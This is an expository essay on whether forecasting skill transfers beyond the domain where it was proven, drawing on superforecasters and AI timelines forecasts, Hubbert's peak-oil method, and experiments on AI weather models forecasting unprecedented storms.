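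The layperson still has to decide which domain a forecaster's track record covers. Goldman defines an expert as an expert in some domain, and a superforecaster's domain could be "forecasting" or "world politics over the next few months". A question about AI in 2030 belongs to the first but not the second. The Good Judgment Project's scores fit both descriptions equally well, so we need scores on other subjects to decide between them. The ones we have, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, favour a domain somewhere between the two.

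Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is about experts who pass judgement on fields other than their own, such as the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne argues that these experts should usually be much less confident, because they tend to lack either the other field's evidence or the skill to weigh it. He says that experts who claim their skills carry over need good evidence of this, and that feeling competent isn't enough, since people who lack a skill are often badly placed to notice.

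Superforecasters are an awkward case for this view because they regularly judge other people's fields and do well. One could argue that forecasting is their field, and that the trespassers are specialists who start making predictions, such as the AI researchers who answered "about 2054". This defence works best where specialists have no advantage in prediction. In AI they seem to have had a modest advantage, and superforecasters who relied on general habits did worse as a result.

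Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that its reliability depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain patterns a person could learn, and the person must have had enough practice with feedback to learn them. Drawing on this work, Mellers and colleagues name weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as well calibrated in their own domains. They list parole officers and investment managers among those whose predictions have often been poor.

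Kahneman and Klein also pointed out that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and have no skill at others, without noticing where their skill ends. A nurse might be very good at seeing that a patient is about to get worse but have no special ability to predict who will be well a year later, because the nurse rarely finds out how those patients fared.

Their conditions concern quick intuitive judgements, and superforecasters mostly reason slowly and on paper. But feedback matters for slow reasoning too. The Good Judgment Project's questions closed within months and everyone saw their scores, so people could learn how much weight to give to a news story. Forecasters of long-term risk get no comparable feedback. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a domain with extreme stakes, slow feedback on accuracy and few good short-term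 indicators of long-run outcomes, and they consider ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for it. Tetlock had reason to argue the opposite, since he helped to found the Good Judgment Project.

### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to "AI 2027"

A forecaster's record can also be used to support a bolder claim about the same subject. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that described year by year how AI might develop. ChatGPT did not yet exist, as the magazine Asterisk noted in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). In April 2025 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over writing software and then advances to superintelligence, all during 2027.

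Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented the 2021 essay as a reason to take the new scenario seriously. "He got it all right," wrote the blog's author, Scott Alexander, who had helped write the scenario. Alexander then listed some exceptions. For example, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024.

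In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an independent reader judged 19 of the essay's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 completely correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 wrong. The share of completely correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The reader was most impressed by specific claims about money and computing power, such as the amount of computation in the largest training run by 2024.

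That is a good record, but far from "all right". It is hard to score, because the essay gave no probabilities and only one person graded it. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and we hear most about the essay that turned out well. In Kokotajlo's favour, the essay anticipated rapid progress when most forecasters did not. The superforecasters and experts who entered the 2022 tournament still underestimated progress a year later, with more information.

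The AI Futures Project has since graded the new scenario several times. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written early in the year, put measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that by August progress was at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Todd counts "AI 2027" among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

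The assessment changed again in November, when METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November at under 4%. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

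So the trust people placed in Kokotajlo because of the 2021 essay has mostly proved justified for AI's near future. But it's not clear which forecast a trusting reader should have adopted. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and by August it had moved to November 2027. The 2021 essay gives no reason to prefer either date. A track record is a reason to trust a person, but that person's forecasts can differ from each other by more than they differ from their critics' forecasts.

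The part of "AI 2027" that most people argue about is also further from Kokotajlo's successful predictions. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar point in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* about the METR estimate, which is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. People who doubt that superintelligence will follow soon have usually argued that this later step depends on slower things, such as collecting data in other fields, so faster AI research alone gives them little reason to change their minds. The same is true of predictions about revenue, benchmark scores and computing power, however accurate. They raise confidence that Kokotajlo understands how the AI industry moves, which the first half of the scenario depends on. The second half depends on how AI would perform outside the industry, where there is almost no record to go by.

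### AI forecasters on harder questions

Transfer is easier to test in forecasting systems built on language models, since the same system can answer thousands of questions on every subject in an afternoon. ForecastBench compares these systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, while "market" questions come from prediction websites and concern events such as elections and wars. In July 2026, several systems reached parity with the superforecasters overall, and one of them, by a company called Cassi AI, became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test because they often require judgement about novel events.

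Good Judgment disputes that in *Not So Fast*, which points out that the market questions include whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which climate data can mostly answer. It adds that one earlier model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices in its instructions, so the model may have done little more than copy them. Earlier in the year, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-term, although the benchmark asks about periods of up to ten years.

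On the benchmark's index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, calculates that a forecaster who copied the market price they were shown would score about 70.9 on market questions. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. ForecastBench's runs of ordinary models scored 68.1 when the models were given the price and only 51.5 when they were not.

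For most of these systems, a respectable score on market questions gives little reason to trust them on questions no market has priced, which are often the ones governments and companies most want answered. Cassi's system and the superforecasters are exceptions, as each seems to have added information beyond the market price. But the superforecasters' result rests on 57 resolved questions, and they saw the prices too. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should at least replace the two-year-old comparison.

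Professionals narrowly beat the bots in the summer 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, but they had won by much more a year earlier. Wilson gives their lead over the best bots as about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Even in the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The dispute is now less about whether bots match professionals on short-term questions than about how quickly that parity disappears on other kinds.

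Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how much more or less likely a stock market crash would become if a certain party won an election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

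Causal questions are harder still. If a bad economy makes an opposition victory more likely, then the economy will tend to be bad after the opposition wins, even if the winners did nothing to cause it. A forecaster could therefore be right about how the economy will do if the opposition wins without telling a voter what effect their vote would have. Real elections happen once, so nobody can check a causal forecast against what would have happened if the other party had won. The Institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This lets them measure the correlation r between ordinary and causal forecasting, though in a much simpler world than ours.

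AI progress is a third weak spot. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI superforecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5%, a few months before it happened. AI systems that learned from human forecasters' methods seem to have picked up this weakness too, so when the two agree, they may be wrong for the same reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8% to the chance that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement suggests that the systems are competent by human standards, but nobody will know until 2040 whether the human forecast was any good.

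The same essay gives an example of how people use doubts about transfer. Alexander asked the two systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause many of his allies had just funded. They answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside what AI superforecasters are good at, and admitted that this was the first time one of their answers had challenged one of his views. The doubt is reasonable, since superforecasters have a poor record on AI, but it would be more convincing if he had raised it before seeing the forecasts. Anyone who consults a forecaster on an unfamiliar subject can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and sticking to that even if the answer is unwelcome.

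## Hidden conditions: why Hubbert's method fitted the United States and failed for the world

People who use a forecasting method rarely know everything its accuracy depends on, because some of the necessary conditions have held in every case they have seen. Hubbert's method for forecasting oil production is a useful example because the calculation is short and enough time has passed to compare his American and world forecasts with the outcomes.

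### The calculation

The method treats oil as a fixed stock. Let U be the total amount that people will ever extract, Q the amount they have extracted so far, and P the output per year. In the form that Hubbert later adopted:

P = rQ(1 − Q/U)

Here r is the yearly growth rate at the beginning, when almost all the oil is still in the ground and the bracket, the share of the oil that remains, is close to 1. At that stage output grows in proportion to Q. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* (Jones and Willms, 2018) treats Q as a stand-in for the size of the oil economy, including its equipment and customers. As the bracket shrinks, output grows more slowly and then declines.

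P is zero when Q is 0 or U. Between those points, the graph of P against Q is a parabola, so output peaks when Q = U/2, at r × U/2 × 1/2 = rU/4.

Suppose U is 200 billion barrels and the peak is 3 billion barrels a year, about the height that Hubbert forecast, according to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*. Then r is 4 × 3/200, or 0.06. The United States had extracted about 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956. The formula then gives an output of 2.3 billion barrels a year, close to the actual 2.4 billion in 1955. The time until the peak is ln(U/Q − 1)/r, or 17 years, which puts the peak in 1973.

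If U is 150 billion, the peak comes when Q reaches 75 billion. An r of about 0.071 then matches 1955 output, and the peak falls in late 1964. Raising U by a third, from 150 billion to 200 billion, delays the peak by about eight years.

In 1956 Hubbert drew the curves by hand on a grid rather than using this formula, as Deming (2023) points out in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. Each rectangle of the American graph stood for 25 billion barrels, so a total of 150 billion allowed six rectangles under the curve, and the country had already used a little more than two. Because output was still rising and the curve needed room for a long decline, Hubbert concluded that it was almost impossible to draw it with a peak much later than 1965. The larger total added only two rectangles, so it delayed the peak by just a few years.

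*Methods of forecasting future oil supply* (Brandt, 2009) dates Hubbert's first use of the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that Q follows under the formula, to 1959. Jones and Willms treat the 1956 world curve as logistic too, but the numbers don't fit. Hubbert's world forecast implies an r of 0.04, which in the formula gives a world output of about 3.3 billion barrels in 1956. Actual output that year was about 5 billion.

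The American total was also partly a matter of judgement. The geologist Lewis Weeks had estimated 110 billion barrels for the land area. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion and added 20 billion for offshore oil, which gave a best estimate of 150 billion. He then added 50 billion to allow for error, and AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* describes this addition as arbitrary. The famous date of 1970 came from the higher total, while the best estimate gave 1965.

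### Two forecasts and their outcomes

| Forecast of 1956 | Hubbert's figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US total | 150 to 200 billion barrels | 239 billion extracted by 2021 |
| Year of US peak | About 1965 to 1970 | 1970, but output passed that peak in 2018 |
| Height of US peak | About 3 billion barrels a year | 3.5 billion in 1970, 4.5 billion in 2019 |
| World total | 1,250 billion barrels | 1,423 billion extracted by 2016 |
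| Year of world peak | About 2000 | Output still setting records in 2018 |
| Height of world peak | 12.5 billion barrels a year | Passed in 1966; 34 billion in 2018 |

American output fell after 1970, as Hubbert had predicted, but more slowly than he had predicted. In 2008 it was 1.8 billion barrels, compared with about 1.2 billion from the formula with U at 200 billion. New fields in Alaska, which the 1956 estimate had left out, account for part of the difference. Companies then began to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways through the rock and cracking it with high-pressure fluid. By 2019 the country was producing 4.5 billion barrels a year, compared with 0.7 billion from the formula.

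Hubbert got the date of the American peak right with a total that was too low. The physicist Alfred Cavallo calculated in *Hubbert’s model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) that a total of 350 billion barrels would have put the peak in 1982. By 2005 the US Geological Survey's estimate was at least 360 billion, including liquids from natural gas. A forecaster in the 1950s who used Hubbert's method with a more accurate total would therefore have got a worse date. Deming complains that history forgot critics such as Richard Gonzalez, who wrote in 1957 that 300 billion was a reasonable figure. Gonzalez's figure was closer than Hubbert's, though Hubbert's forecast was a much better guide to the 1970 peak.

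Cavallo explains this by noting that much of the extra oil was in deep water that nobody could yet drill, or came slowly from further work on old fields, so it made little difference to the date of the peak. On this account, U should include only the oil that producers can reach fairly easily with the technology and prices of the time. That is plausible, but it makes the method harder to use elsewhere, because forecasters have to estimate this amount before the peak.

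Past output can't supply the estimate of the total, U. Cavallo fitted the formula to American output from 1911 to 1961, assuming totals from 150 billion to 600 billion barrels, and the curve explained between 99.46% and 99.91% of the variation every time. Brandt cites a case in which fitting the curve to world output before 1970, with no limit on U, gave a total of 2.57 quadrillion barrels, about a thousand times what geologists estimate.

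For the world, Hubbert started from Weeks's estimate of about 1,000 billion barrels, which included 155 billion for the Middle East. New discoveries had already made the Middle East figure far too low, so Hubbert raised it to 375 billion, which he called a rough order-of-magnitude figure. He forecast that world output would peak at about two and a half times its level at the time, but it passed that level within ten years. His forecast also implied that half of his estimated total of 1,250 billion barrels would still be in the ground in 2000, but the world had extracted that entire amount by 2011. Output in 2016 was 35 billion barrels, including natural gas liquids, which Hubbert had left out.

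Later forecasters used larger totals but still put the peak too early. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted in 1998 that world output would peak shortly after 2000. Campbell's estimate of the world total rose from 1,575 billion barrels in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002. Ryan's *Hubbert's Peak* quotes a magazine article, based on an interview with the geologist Kenneth Deffeyes, that put the peak "between two and six years" away. In 2010 another forecaster said the peak had come in 2009, at 30.4 billion barrels.

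Jones and Willms updated the method by fitting the logistic curve to world data up to 2016. The fit looked very good, but it gave a total of 1,922 billion barrels and a peak in 2001. The oil already extracted and the proven reserves came to 3,130 billion barrels, and output was still rising.

### What the American success depended on

Cavallo first argued in a 2004 paper that Hubbert's curve describes an economy more than geology. No physical law makes output follow it. It worked for the United States because the country had stable markets, fast-growing demand, cheap imports and a reasonable estimate of its accessible oil.

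The markets were stable because the Texas Railroad Commission and similar bodies in other states limited output to match demand, which held prices well above costs. In the late 1950s foreign oil threatened this arrangement because it could reach East Coast ports at 60% to 70% below the American price, so the Eisenhower administration restricted imports in 1959. Cavallo argues that without these restrictions, American output would in effect have peaked in 1957. The world market has no comparable authority. OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, tries to keep prices high but has no similar way of settling disputes. After the Iranian revolution of 1979 drove up prices, world demand fell by about 16%.

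American demand grew by 4.7% a year in the 1950s and 3.9% in the 1960s, and fast growth makes the predicted peak date less sensitive to errors in U, the estimated total of recoverable oil. If most of the oil is still in the ground, doubling U delays the formula's peak by roughly ln 2/r years, the time output takes to double. With r at 0.06, the delay is 12 years. World consumption grew by only about 1.2% a year between 1990 and 2002, and with r at 0.012 the delay would be 58 years. Cavallo adds that with such slow growth, output might stay on a plateau for decades without a clear peak.

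Imports let American producers behave as though oil were unlimited. Imports supplied about 16% of American demand in 1958 and 27% in 1972. If a producer had held oil back hoping for a higher price, foreign oil would have taken its place, so it made sense to keep pumping. When domestic output peaked, consumers hardly noticed. If imports had not filled the gap, prices would have jumped, demand would have fallen, and output would have peaked earlier, however much recoverable oil there was.

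The world as a whole can't import oil. Cavallo expected that once production had begun to decline in all but a few countries, the remaining producers would see that they could earn more by pumping less and charging more. The date of the peak would then depend much more on their decisions and their relations with each other than on how much oil was left.

Estimates of the accessible oil were also better for the United States. State agencies and the American Petroleum Institute published reliable figures on output and reserves, and by 1960 the data showed that companies were finding only about one large field a year, down from five in the late 1940s. Forecasters of world output long had to rely on doubtful statements from producing countries and companies, or on databases that the public couldn't see.

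Better figures could have fixed the problem with reserves, and a calmer century might have kept markets stable, but the world as a whole cannot import oil. Conditions that can hold for a part but not for the whole are the main danger in extending a method from one to the other. A town can grow by attracting people from other towns, and a shop can win customers from its rivals by cutting prices, but a method based on either would fail if applied to every town or every shop at once.

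Adding regions together can also change the shape of the production curve. Suppose two regions each have 100 billion barrels and an r of 0.06, and one peaks 40 years after the other. Each peaks at 1.5 billion barrels a year. Their combined production stays nearly flat throughout those 40 years, between about 1.96 and 2.13 billion barrels a year. Someone who treated them as one region with 200 billion barrels and the same r would forecast a sharp peak at 3 billion.

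Brandt describes a real forecast with a similar problem. In 2000, analysts at the US Energy Information Administration noted that when American output peaked, proven reserves equalled about ten years of output. They assumed world output would grow by 2% a year until the world reached the same ratio, then fall by 10% a year. But they applied the rule to a much broader measure than proven reserves, one that included undiscovered oil, and they treated the world as a single region. When Brandt applied the rule separately to ten regions of different sizes, total output had a much gentler peak.

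The curve occasionally fits even though the assumed cause is wrong. Deming cites hard coal in Pennsylvania, where output rose and fell almost exactly as Hubbert's curve would suggest. Output fell because demand declined, while there was still coal left in the ground.

### How strong was the evidence from one country?

A rough calculation shows how much one success should have raised confidence in Hubbert's method. Suppose a sceptic in 1956 gave the method a 10% chance of being reliable. If it was reliable, there was perhaps an 80% chance that the peak would fall between 1965 and 1970. If it was worthless, the peak was equally likely to come in any of the next 30 years, so the chance was 20%. When the peak came in 1970, the sceptic's odds that the method was reliable should have risen by a factor of four, which raises the probability from 10% to about 31%.

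Even this is probably too generous, because other people made similar forecasts by other means. Brandt lists six individuals or groups whose forecasts, published between 1952 and 1958, all placed the American peak between 1960 and 1973. Analysts from Chase Manhattan Bank forecast a peak in about 1970 one month before Hubbert did. If any sensible forecaster had a 50% chance of hitting the period that Hubbert named, the sceptic's confidence should rise only from 10% to 15%. Brandt suggests that the agreement may show that the American peak was foreseeable 10 or 15 years ahead. If so, Hubbert's curve worked under the conditions of the United States in the 1950s and need not work anywhere else.

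In Hubbert's favour, his oil forecast was not obvious. In the early 1960s the country could have raised its output by about half just by opening idle wells, and most people found an early peak hard to believe. The 1956 paper also forecast that American natural gas output would peak at about 1970, and it did peak a few years later. But most American gas came from oil wells, so this was hardly an independent success. When the government let gas prices rise, producers found new supplies, and Cavallo reported in 2005 that output was about twice what Hubbert's method had implied.

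The 1956 paper itself contained reasons for doubt. It used Ohio and Illinois, two states with long production histories, as illustrations. Ohio's output had peaked in the 1890s and declined slowly ever since. Illinois's output had peaked, declined for about 25 years, and then risen to a much higher peak in 1940 after companies began to search for oil with seismographs. Hubbert expected a third cycle in Illinois. Yet he drew a single peak for the United States and for the world, without explaining why they should resemble Ohio more than Illinois. Ohio no longer fits a single peak either, since its output was higher in 2019 than in the 1890s.

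Nobody tested the bell shape on a large number of regions until 2007, when Brandt compared six simple models on 139 output curves, from American states and regions up to groups of countries. The models were a bell curve, a straight-line rise and fall, and an exponential rise and fall, each in a symmetric version and in one that let the decline differ from the rise. Models with more parameters almost always fit better, so Brandt used a score that penalises extra ones. No model was clearly the best overall. The straight lines, which nobody had proposed as a law of oil production, were the best fit for 26 of the regions.

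Brandt compared how well each shape described the past, which is easier than predicting the future. In *Hubbert’s Unreliability-1* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006), Nehring tested what Hubbert's method would have predicted in 1964 for an old oil region, California's San Joaquin Valley, using only the information available then. By 1964, companies seemed to have found more than 90% of the valley's oil. The method gave an eventual total of 8 to 9.5 billion barrels and an output of 58 to 83 million barrels in 1980, but output reached a record 245 million barrels in 1982. Repeating the exercise from 1982 gave a total of about 12 billion barrels, but by 2000 the known total was 16 billion. Almost none of the increase after 1982 came from new fields, because companies had learned to get more oil out of giant fields discovered by 1911.

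Cavallo's account doesn't easily explain this example, since the valley had the same stable markets and cheap imports as the rest of the country. The example also counts against the idea that extra oil from old fields comes out too slowly to matter. Nehring may have picked a region where the method did badly, and this one California valley accounts for a small part of American output. Still, the example shows that Hubbert's method could fail within the country where it had succeeded.

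Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources*, recommend extrapolating from past trends in well-explored regions and relying on geological methods in less explored ones. By that standard, curve-fitting suited the United States in 1956 much better than it suited the world. But the San Joaquin Valley was thoroughly explored in 1964, so thorough exploration is not sufficient either. Brandt concludes that simple models can probably predict the decade of a peak, given the right total for recoverable oil, but should not be expected to predict the year.

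### Replies from the method's defenders

Some of Hubbert's defenders say he was forecasting conventional oil, the kind that flows from ordinary wells, and that shale oil and tar sands don't count. *Another wake up call for the world's biggest oil junkie*, by campaigners who warn about peak oil, credits a 1976 update by Hubbert with correctly predicting that conventional oil would peak in 2005. Cavallo, though critical of the method, also expected conventional output to peak by 2025.

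This is a fair reply about the recent American boom. Hubbert listed oil shale and tar sands separately in 1956, and based his totals on the methods then in use, which did not include fracturing shale. But it doesn't explain why the 1956 world forecast failed, because world output passed the predicted maximum in 1966, decades before the shale boom. Narrowing the definition of oil also makes the forecast less useful to anyone who wants to know whether there will be enough fuel. Jimmy Carter told Americans in 1977 that oil and gas were "simply running out", and Deming argues that beliefs like this led governments to waste money. An accurate date for the peak of conventional oil would not have corrected that belief.

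Others blame prices and politics for pushing output off the curve. Resilience's *Clarifying the Hubbert model* says that the method works best in free markets and that output tends to return to the curve after a disturbance, as it says happened after the oil crises of 1973 to 1984. High prices and embargoes can delay a peak, because they leave more oil in the ground for later. But they reduce output in the meantime, so they can't explain why the world has produced nearly three times as much per year as Hubbert's predicted maximum. If the method needs free markets, its best-known success is also hard to explain, because the United States of the 1950s and 1960s did not have a free oil market. Officials in Texas decided how much oil producers could pump, and from 1959 Washington limited imports.

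Another version of this reply is that the data already reflect prices and politics. A forecast in World Oil (2009) made no assumptions about price, politics or technology, on the grounds that these were either contained in the equation or not very important. It estimated that the United States had extracted slightly more than 200 billion barrels and had about 40 billion left to produce. By 2021 the country had extracted 239 billion, close to the forecast total, but it had produced 4.5 billion in 2019 alone and there was no sign that oil was about to run out.

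The defenders' safest argument is that oil is finite, so output must peak one day. Hubbert was right to insist on this when many in the industry talked as if growth could go on for ever, but a finite supply doesn't determine when the peak will come. Hubbert himself wrote that output could pass through "one or several maxima" before it fell to zero. Falling demand may also cause a peak before scarcity does, as it did for Pennsylvania's coal. When Jones and Willms changed Hubbert's equation to let reserves grow with technology and fitted it to the same world data, the estimated peak moved from 2001 to about 2052.

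## A new place or a new extreme: two kinds of out-of-distribution prediction

Weather researchers can delete part of the past from a model's training data, fit the model again, and test it on the kind of weather they deleted. This is close to rerunning history under different conditions. Nobody can do that for American oil to find out whether Hubbert's method would still have worked without import controls.

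A prediction is out of distribution if it concerns cases unlike those used to build or test the method. The new cases may come from another place or be more extreme than any earlier case. Experiments on weather models show that a method can work in a new place and still fail on a new extreme.

### Deleting the strongest storms

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state a few hours later. To forecast several days ahead, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. These models are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Most of them rely on patterns fitted to the data and contain no physics equations.

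Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model from NVIDIA, and weather data from 1979 to 2015. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In about a quarter of the training samples, the pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly indicates a tropical cyclone of at least Category 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. In 5% of samples it was below 970 hPa, their threshold for Category 5.

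They prepared five versions of the training data and trained five models on each, 25 in all, because networks that start from different random settings end up slightly different.

| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, none with a strong tropical storm | About as good as with the full data |
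| No strong storms | Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None in the western Pacific | Only the samples with strong storms there | In the Pacific, often well below 970 hPa |
| None in the North Atlantic | Only the samples with strong storms there | In the Atlantic, often well below 970 hPa |

The random version was a control. Its models also had a quarter less data, but they did about as well as the models with all the data, so the reduction alone was not enough to spoil the forecasts.

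The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. For each storm, every model produced 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day, is a typical case. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the models trained on the full data showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. All the forecasts from the models trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then staying above 980 hPa.

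The same pattern held across the 20 storms. When a forecast began before the storm had reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms were roughly right for a day, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply as the pressure neared the lowest tropical values in their training data. When a forecast began with the storm already past 988 hPa, they predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. A forecaster relying on these models would have expected a moderately strong storm and had no sign that anything was wrong.

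The models trained without strong storms from only one ocean basin did much better in that basin. Those without strong Pacific storms matched the full-data models on 3 of the 13 Pacific storms and were less accurate on the rest, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. The Pacific test was the harder of the two, since about half of all the deleted samples came from the western Pacific and only about 9% from the North Atlantic. Even partial success surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly reveal location and a network could have learned that Pacific storms never become strong.

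All the models' training data also included many winter storms from the middle latitudes, whose pressure often falls below 988 hPa, but these didn't help with tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from moisture condensing in warm, rising air, and their strongest winds are close to the centre. Storms in the middle latitudes are driven by temperature differences between air masses. In the tropics, lower pressure goes with stronger wind, while elsewhere the link is much looser and very low pressure often occurs with light winds. So the models trained without strong tropical cyclones had seen pressures of 965 hPa, but never in a tropical cyclone.

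### Why the ordinary scores gave no warning

The models trained without strong storms scored about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, the paths of tropical cyclones and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. Someone choosing among the 25 models by these scores would have had no reason to avoid the five that failed.

A global average can hide large errors in tropical cyclones, partly because cyclones cover so little of the globe. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's squared error at those points started at the global average and then doubled, the global average would rise by only 0.5%. Most tropical cyclones are far weaker than Category 5, so the strongest storms occupy even fewer points.

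The full-data models seem to have succeeded because their training data included similar storms, not because they had learned physics that the other models lacked. Sun and colleagues checked one physical law, the balance between pressure and wind inside a cyclone. ERA5 obeys it, but within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre none of the forecasts did, and the full-data models were no better than the others.

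Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because they learn from data in the same way, but they tested only one model and one kind of extreme. An older experiment, described in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), gives some support. A network trained on a chaotic system defined by three equations reproduced it almost perfectly when the training data covered the whole system, but did very badly on any part left out. The missing parts didn't have to be extreme, so the lack of similar training cases may matter more than how extreme the values are.

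There is at least one apparent counterexample. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents StormGen, a model that creates plausible storms from six hours of observed rain. Its developers trained it without the 96 most extreme storm samples, and it still generated storms in that range. But they specified the extreme storm type, whereas FourCastNet had to predict an extreme storm from the weather, which is harder.

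### Unprecedented in Dubai

In April 2024 Dubai flooded after a storm that brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 kilometres across. The heaviest such rainfall in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, forecast a peak of 55 millimetres. FuXi, another AI model, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 millimetres.

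*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), by the same team, argues that GraphCast's Dubai forecast was a case of translocation, meaning that the model applied patterns it had learned from other places. The training data included many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. The paper reserves "extrapolation" for predicting a strong event from weaker ones, which FourCastNet could not do. When GraphCast faced five storms that each brought more than 90 millimetres, among the heaviest of their type in the hemisphere, its forecasts were far too low.

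The evidence for translocation in Dubai is indirect. The proper test would have been to retrain GraphCast without the similar storms, but that would have taken too much computation. The team instead calculated which parts of the world influence GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai, and found that they stretch from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. GraphCast could therefore have learned from distant storms, but this doesn't prove that it did.

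A local record therefore isn't necessarily a new extreme for the model. London had never recorded 40°C before 2022, but summer afternoons that hot are common in Baghdad. For a model trained on data from the whole world, forecasting 40°C in London may be closer to applying what it learned elsewhere to a new place than to predicting beyond the range of its training data.

### The argument over record-breaking weather

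*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) is the first global comparison of AI and physics-based forecasts on record-breaking weather. It counts a record whenever the temperature or wind at a point on land went beyond anything in ERA5 for that point and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Three AI models mostly beat the leading physics-based forecast, a single high-resolution run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), over all the weather of 2020, but the physics-based forecast was more accurate on the records at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions had a soft cap.

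In October, two other groups objected to the comparison. The three AI models give one number for each forecast and are trained to minimize squared error, so their best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. A single run of a physical model gives one possible outcome, which can be hotter or colder than that average. Suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. A perfect forecast of the average is 38°C. On days when the record falls, the temperature averages about 41°C, so the forecast looks 3 degrees too cool, and on days above 42°C it looks nearly 5 degrees too cool. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast is perfect. Lerch and colleagues described this problem with judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes.

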